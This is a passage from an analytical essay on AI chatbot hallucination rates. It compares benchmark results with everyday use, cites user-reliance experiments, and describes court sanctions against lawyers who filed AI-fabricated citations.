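| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
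| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Web search helped greatly with research and medicine but did nothing for GPT-5.2 on law, and Claude did slightly worse at programming with it.

In the three subjects that required citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own mistakes. They found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came back later, depending on the model, so other causes may also contribute, such as follow-up questions that ask for finer detail. Error rates fell in programming, where the follow-ups usually narrowed the task.

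HalluHard is good evidence that models from late 2025 still failed often on demanding specialist work, but poor evidence of how often they misled ordinary users, partly because the grading is so strict. The legal grader fails a claim if the citation has the wrong year or if the source supports only part of the claim. As a result, many failures are unsupported statements that may be true. The grader also agreed with human annotators on 88% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, though the two annotators agreed with each other on only 93%.

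The questions are also less natural than the conversational format suggests. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions, and one asks the model to discuss protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment "according to authoritative guidelines", a phrase few patients would use. One programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol, which encourages a model to invent some if it can't name five real ones.

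### Hard for people and hard for models

Harder questions produce more errors almost by definition if "hard" means hard for the model, but less reliably if it means hard for a person. In the conversations that Ren and colleagues checked, 60% of answers about dates and time contained a hallucination, but none of the answers about philosophy, definitions and legal concepts did.

The amount of training data on a subject seems to matter more. GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 29% of HalluHard's Python answers and 62% of those in Elixir, a much less common programming language. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, others about works they had made up. The models more often abstained on the invented works and guessed about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that training data usually contains traces of a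 real but obscure work, enough to prompt a guess but too little for the model to answer correctly.

This also limits the argument about false premises. A question about something entirely fictional may be easier for a model than one about a real thing it barely knows. NewsGuard's false stories are different because they concern real people and events, and websites repeat them.

The length of a task matters too, but perhaps not much. In a January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer. According to SaaStr, a website about the software business, the success rate was 70% on simpler tasks and 66% on harder ones. These rates measure whether Claude completed the task, and it can fail to do so without saying anything false.

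### When members of the public ask for medical advice

A question that a model can answer may become hard when an ordinary person asks it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment conducted with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

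The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later had language models play the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
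| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of the chatbot users.

The scenarios were the same whether the models worked alone or with people, so harder medical problems can't explain the difference. Some of the drop occurred before the model answered. When people described the symptoms themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, averaging about 69%, which is 26 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user later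 mentioned more symptoms.

A larger loss, of at least 34 points, occurred because users often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even after the model had mentioned it. The models gave users an average of 2.2 possible conditions, only a third of which were on the doctors' lists, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

This is a failure of interaction, and hallucination is only a small part of it. A chatbot may make no false statement when it suggests a plausible illness from half the symptoms, or when the user ignores its correct suggestion. The models also made real errors. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain. Two people described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down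 in a dark room.

Benchmark scores did little to predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Patients simulated by a language model did much better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did. This is a reason for caution about HalluHard, which also uses a language model to play the user.

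All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But as Bean and colleagues point out, a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

### Why everyday questions may be easier

Benchmark makers often remove the questions that models can answer, as OpenAI did when it built SimpleQA. A benchmark made this way probably overstates how often models get everyday questions wrong. One of Google's complaints about Oumi's test was that SimpleQA's questions are unlike real searches.

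Results for the GPT-5 models depend heavily on the questions and settings. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* and from Fan and colleagues.

| Test | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, GPT-5 models | Off | about 1% of claims wrong |
| ChatGPT prompts, gpt-5-thinking | On | 4.5% of claims wrong |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking | On | 5% of questions not answered correctly |
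| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking | Off | 40% of questions answered wrongly |
| HalluHard, gpt-5-thinking | Off | 65% average failure rate |

These rates count different things, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, the rate on real ChatGPT prompts is several times the rate on LongFact, which asks about well-documented subjects, and a small fraction of the rate on HalluHard. Whether benchmarks seem to understate or overstate errors in use therefore depends on which benchmark is taken as typical.

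Much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as rewriting an email, leaves little room for factual error. According to the technology news site TechSpot, an analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming found that most were about practical guidance, finding information and writing. It also found that the non-work share of use outside company accounts rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Non-work questions aren't necessarily easy, since they include questions about one's own health or legal rights.

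The average question people ask a chatbot is probably easier than a question from SimpleQA or HalluHard, but lawyers and researchers may ask questions as hard as the benchmark questions.

### How the mix of questions sets the error rate

The overall error rate depends on the share of each kind of question as well as on the model:

overall error rate = share of easy questions × error rate on them + share of hard questions × error rate on them

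Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of questions are easy, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. A benchmark of only hard questions and a benchmark of only easy ones would both be accurate for their own questions, but the first would show an error rate nearly eight times the overall rate, and the second about a quarter of it.

The mix can also change while the model stays the same:

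| Share of hard questions | Error rate on easy ones | Error rate on hard ones | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 1% | 30% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 15% | 4.9% |

The error rate in use more than doubles between the first two rows, although the model hasn't changed. In the last row, developers have halved the model's error rate on both kinds of question. A benchmark with a fixed set of questions would correctly show a 50% improvement, but errors in use would still be about a quarter more common than in the first row. Difficulty could therefore make the trend in use differ from the benchmark trend, provided that the share of hard questions keeps rising.

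Another possible cause is that models improve more on easy questions than on hard ones. In the first row, hard questions make up a tenth of use but account for 77% of the errors. Halving the error rate on easy questions alone would lower the overall rate only from 3.9% to about 3.5%.

Some evidence suggests that models have improved less on the hardest questions. *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled benchmark that compares models' output with a reference world, has a hard subset of 12 tasks on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, averaged 15.5% on these tasks, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.1% and 17.8%. But the tasks are artificial, and selecting tasks that many models failed favours those on which newer models also did badly. On HalluHard, whose questions are closer to real work, the failure rate fell from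 65% for GPT-5-thinking to 54% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

### Tested and deployed settings

A difference in error rates between a benchmark and everyday use may come from the model and its settings rather than the questions. Developers usually publish results for their newest models, often with search on and plenty of reasoning. Many people use a free or older model, or one that answers quickly without searching.

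HalluHard shows how large this effect can be, because it gives every model and setting the same kind of opening questions. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, had an average failure rate of 85%, more than twice that of GPT-5.2-thinking with search. Turning off search doubled Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 30% to 60%. If a developer published the 30% figure but users had search switched off, the published rate would be half the rate users saw, even if their questions were no harder than the benchmark's.

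The amount of reasoning has a less consistent effect. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims with reasoning off and 29% at the low setting. Its failure rate then rose to 34% at the medium setting and fell to 26% at the high one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 45% at every setting.

Test settings can also make error rates higher on a benchmark than in a product. Most published SimpleQA scores are for models without search, and in Oumi's test, Google's search summaries got far fewer of the same questions wrong.

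It is unknown how much of the gap settings explain overall, because there seem to be no public figures on the share of use with search on or at each level of reasoning. A little more is known about the choice of model. Anthropic (2026) found that its strongest class of model, Opus, accounted for 51% of use on paid accounts in February 2026, so about half of use went to weaker models even among people who could choose Opus. These users chose Opus somewhat more often for programming than for education, which suggests that they partly match the model to the difficulty of the task. That would reduce errors on hard questions compared with choosing a model at random.

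### Whether people bring harder tasks as models improve

The best evidence that tasks get harder as models improve comes from programming. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies that use Cursor, an AI programming tool. The study covered July 2025 to March 2026. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%, with messages classed as highly complex rising by 68% and those classed as low complexity by only 22%. Developers first used better models to do more of the same kind of work, then moved to harder tasks after four to six weeks.

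Growth at these rates would change the mix only moderately. If 10% of messages were hard at the start and the rest were easy, about 13% would be hard at the end. With the error rates in the example above and no change in the model, the overall error rate would rise from 3.9% to about 4.8% in eight months. A modest improvement in the model would offset that increase. Cursor conducted this study of its own customers with an economist at the University of Chicago, and the study reports no error rates. The company has an interest in showing that better models lead people to use its product more.

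The evidence suggests that requests to general chatbots are getting easier, at least over short periods. Anthropic compared a million Claude.ai conversations from February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. The average education needed to write the user's messages fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task fell by about two minutes. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. Newer users brought simpler requests, and some programming work had moved from the chatbot to other Anthropic products, which would make the remaining conversations look easier.

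Questions can get simpler on average even while some users become more ambitious. In the same report, the education needed to understand a user's messages rose by almost a year for each year since the user had signed up. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after joining and have tried twice as many kinds of task, though more varied tasks aren't necessarily harder. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show that anyone's questions got harder either, because it didn't follow the same people over time. Early users may have had more technical jobs from the start, and people who found Claude useless have presumably stopped using it.

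Even if experienced users ask harder questions, they don't necessarily get more wrong answers. Anthropic found that conversations by people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, even when compared on similar tasks. These users may have learned to write better prompts. But Anthropic used Claude to judge whether the conversations had succeeded, so a false answer that neither Claude nor the user noticed could have counted as a success.

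## How reliance turns errors into consequences

Even if people's questions don't get harder, AI errors can do more harm when people use more of the answers and check fewer of them. The harm depends on how many errors go uncaught:

uncaught errors = answers used × error rate × share not caught

Suppose a model's error rate halves, while its users become much less careful.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
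| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors that users catch | 60% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors, as a share of answers | 4% | 4.5% |
| Uncaught errors, if use grows from 1 million answers to 2 million | 40,000 | 90,000 |

The model makes half as many errors per answer, but slightly more of its answers mislead someone, even before any growth in use.

In this example, less checking cancels out the better model only because users caught most errors at the start. When the error rate halves, uncaught errors per answer can rise only if the share that users miss more than doubles, which is impossible if they already miss half or more. If users had caught 20% of errors at first and none later, uncaught errors would have fallen from 8% of answers to 5%.

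### How many people use the answers

Some of the best international figures are about news. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveys people online each year for its *Digital News Report*. The 2026 survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% call AI their main source of news.

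The rise in chatbot use for news from 7% to 10% means 43% more users. If each user asked as many questions as before, the error rate would have to fall by 30% to keep the number of wrong answers constant. But the growth was mostly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Chatbot use for news did not rise in Britain or the United States (Press Gazette, 2026).

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found a much higher figure for the UK. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that 21% of the 5,397 adults Ofcom interviewed had used AI to get news in the past month. Among people aged 25 to 34, the share was 37%. The Reuters Institute's 10% is an average across dozens of countries and covers only the past week, so it misses occasional users whom Ofcom's question picks up. The Reuters Institute also asked about standalone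 chatbots, whereas some of Ofcom's respondents may have counted the AI summaries in search results. Ofcom first asked the question in 2026, so it has no trend data yet.

The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% across six markets between 2024 and 2025. If the number of questions per user stayed the same, the error rate would have had to fall by 47% in that year to keep the number of wrong answers from rising. This calculation is rough, because new users may ask fewer questions than established ones. OpenAI has reported some improvements that large on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, and others that are much smaller.

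### How often people check

The Reuters Institute also asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4% said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages cover everyone surveyed, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so the 4% figure doesn't mean that chatbot users rarely check. Among those users, about 44% (4 ÷ 9) always or often click through, give or take several points for rounding.

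When chatbot users do click a link, they are more likely than search or social media users to want to verify the news or find out about its source. But a third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them whether a news source is reliable, which means relying on the same kind of system that may have made the error.

People probably overstate how often they check. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a British study by the research company Ipsos for the AOP, a publishers' trade body. In the study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The share was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview, and the presence of an Overview made people 18% less inclined to click. These figures reflect stated intentions, and the study was done for publishers, who lose money when readers don't click. Records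 of actual behavior are better evidence, and browsing data collected by Pew Research Center in 2025 showed that people rarely open the links in Google's summaries.

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. A reader who knows the subject can catch an error without opening a link, and a reader who opens one may find the page doesn't address the claim, as often happens with Google's summaries. None of these surveys measures what share of errors users catch or whether people check less than they used to.

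### How often people accept wrong answers

Experiments can directly measure whether people accept an AI's wrong answers, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They call adopting an AI's answer without scrutiny "cognitive surrender", as distinct from using the AI to aid one's own reasoning.

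Participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

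In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. They followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

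The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The drop in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage. This drop includes questions on which people ignored the chatbot, so the effect was probably larger when they consulted it.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided the problem of tempting answers by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose a model that got nearly all the questions wrong, and in later experiments they used wrong answers prepared in advance. The table gives results from two of the experiments and leaves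 out participants in the larger one who were rewarded for accuracy.

| | No AI available | Wrong AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" (310 people) | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly (experiment with 812 people) | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (same experiment) | 30 | 76 |

The first row matters most for hallucination, because it suggests that when a model fails to abstain, its users become less likely to abstain too. Many people who would have admitted they didn't know the answer gave a false one instead. The effect was about as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as in Google's search summaries, where abstentions fell from 35% to 1%.

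Paying for correct answers helped a little in both sets of experiments. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, participants asked for advice slightly less often, and correct answers with AI available rose from 10% to 17%. Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately told participants whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%, which was still less than half.

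These experiments don't show how often people are misled in ordinary use, where most advice is right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that the three leading models they tried often answered film questions correctly, but all failed on the hardest. People also don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, users often left out a relevant condition that the model had correctly mentioned.

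People who accept wrong advice from AI can still do better than they would without it. A count of uncaught AI errors leaves out the errors that people would have made on their own. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right on average, compared with 46% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people had followed it just as readily whatever its accuracy, they would have matched those working alone with a chatbot that was right only about 36% of the time.

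If ordinary users reject only about a fifth of wrong answers, stopping all checking would raise uncaught errors by a quarter, from about 80% of wrong answers to 100%. A 20% fall in the error rate would offset that increase. For the general public, growth in use is therefore a more likely cause of rising harm than a decline in checking. Less checking could matter more in professions such as law, where people are supposed to verify everything and used to have a good chance of catching errors.

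### Two lawyers who did not check

Failla's sanctions ruling in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* describes in unusual detail how checking can fail. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer for one of the defendants in a trademark suit in New York, filed a brief with many false citations. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent him a list of them. Feldman asked MacMull to run a check on a new draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

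Feldman testified at a hearing in August that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He used vLex, a research service with AI features, then a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then AI once more. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla said that a quarter of his cases did not exist, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

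The only evidence for the three rounds of checks is Feldman's own account. He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors, but Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and never verified them. Three thorough checks would also probably have left fewer fake cases. If each round had independently caught 80% of them, only 0.8% would have survived, and the draft would have needed about 1,750 fake cases for 14 to remain. Either the tools weren't checking whether the cases existed, or they all missed the same ones, or Feldman didn't use them as he described or act on what they found.

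He could have checked his citations at a bar association library that offered access to Westlaw and Lexis, but he told the court that he hadn't had time to go. After he was caught, his written explanation to the court contained a false quotation from *Mata v. Avianca*, and his next brief cited another case that did not exist.

In February 2026 Failla struck the filings and entered a default judgment, so Feldman's client lost the case. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the citations, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The firm attributes the severe outcome mainly to Feldman's persistence after repeated warnings, so the case is not typical, but it shows that an error can have serious consequences even if someone other than the user catches it quickly.

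A Louisiana lawyer drafted a motion with Claude, and his law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft, The Straits Times reports. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, believing it was accurate. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original rulings. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, though he also granted part of the motion.

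In this case, a person checked the draft and caught errors, but nobody checked the corrections. A model can introduce new errors when it rewrites a passage, so the formula's share of errors caught has to be measured on the final text.

Opposing lawyers are usually the next people to check a brief for errors, but they may be using the same AI tools. In a Mississippi case in 2026, a judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides for AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

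### Whether better accuracy makes people less careful

People may use AI more and check it less because it has become more accurate. The evidence for this is indirect. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, and use is higher in countries where trust is higher. Trust could lead people to use chatbots, or good experiences with chatbots could lead people to trust them.

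Shaw and Nave found that participants with more trust in AI were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. For people one standard deviation above the average in trust, the odds were about 3.5 times as high. But they measured trust after the task and didn't test whether greater accuracy had produced that trust.

The third experiment gives some support to the idea that people may reject wrong advice less often when errors become rare, since participants rejected it more often when they saw errors as they happened. But the experiment combined feedback with payment, so the effect can't be attributed to feedback alone. Participants in that group also followed correct advice slightly more often, which suggests they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

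Use can also grow for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Of people who use chatbots for news, 39% say they do so because it is faster than other ways of getting news. Google also shows its summaries to people who did not ask for them.

Checking less can be a sensible response to better accuracy. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

error rate × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check

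Suppose that checking an answer takes 4 minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour of the user's time. At an error rate of 10%, skipping the check wastes an average of 6 minutes per answer, so the user checks every answer. At 5%, skipping it wastes an average of only 3 minutes, so the user stops checking. Uncaught errors rise from zero to 5% of answers, but the user is better off, because the average time lost to errors is less than the 4 minutes previously spent checking each answer.

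This reasoning fails when errors harm other people, because someone who counts only their own time will check too little. Feldman's errors took up the time of other lawyers and a judge, and were part of why his client lost the case. The reasoning also fails when users underestimate how often errors occur.

Errors may become harder to spot as they become rarer, partly because improvements may remove the obvious ones first. In the HalluHard tests, web search removed a larger share of the nonexistent references than of the unsupported claims, which are harder to catch. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found no errors may also read the next one less closely.

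Both arguments are plausible, but neither set of experiments tested them, because the advice was wrong about half the time in one and almost always in the other. A direct test would give people assistants that are wrong 50%, 10% or 2% of the time and compare the share of wrong answers they reject. Rejection rates may already be low when errors are frequent, though. Shaw and Nave found that participants who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident, so people seem poor at noticing even frequent errors.

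### Whether reliance counts against a benchmark

A defender of the benchmarks could object that all of this is about how users behave. A model that gets 5% of a benchmark's questions wrong has the same error rate on that benchmark whether its users catch every error or none. Feldman's failure to read his cases doesn't show that any published hallucination rate was too low.

The objection is correct about the scores, but people also use scores to decide how much to rely on a model. When OpenAI announced that responses with errors were 30% less common in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5.1, it gave users a reason to check less, and a company might cite such a figure when it drops a review step. Publishing the improvement would then increase the share of errors that nobody catches, so the harm would fall by less than the error rate.

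How often this happens is unknown. Feldman blamed the cost of legal databases and a lack of time, not a benchmark. The Louisiana lawyer thought Claude's output was accurate, but the news report doesn't explain why. The reply shows that a 50% fall in the error rate is not enough to conclude that half as many errors will get through, but it doesn't make the benchmark wrong.

Testing that conclusion would require giving people a model's answers and counting the errors they pass on, much as Bean and colleagues tested chatbots together with their users. The results could change which model looks safer. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of questions and its answers always sound certain, so its users pass on 80% of its errors. Another is wrong on 8%, but its answers express doubt when its confidence is low, so its users pass on only 40%. The first would rank higher on an accuracy benchmark, but its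 users would pass on errors from 4% of its answers, compared with 3.2% for the second.
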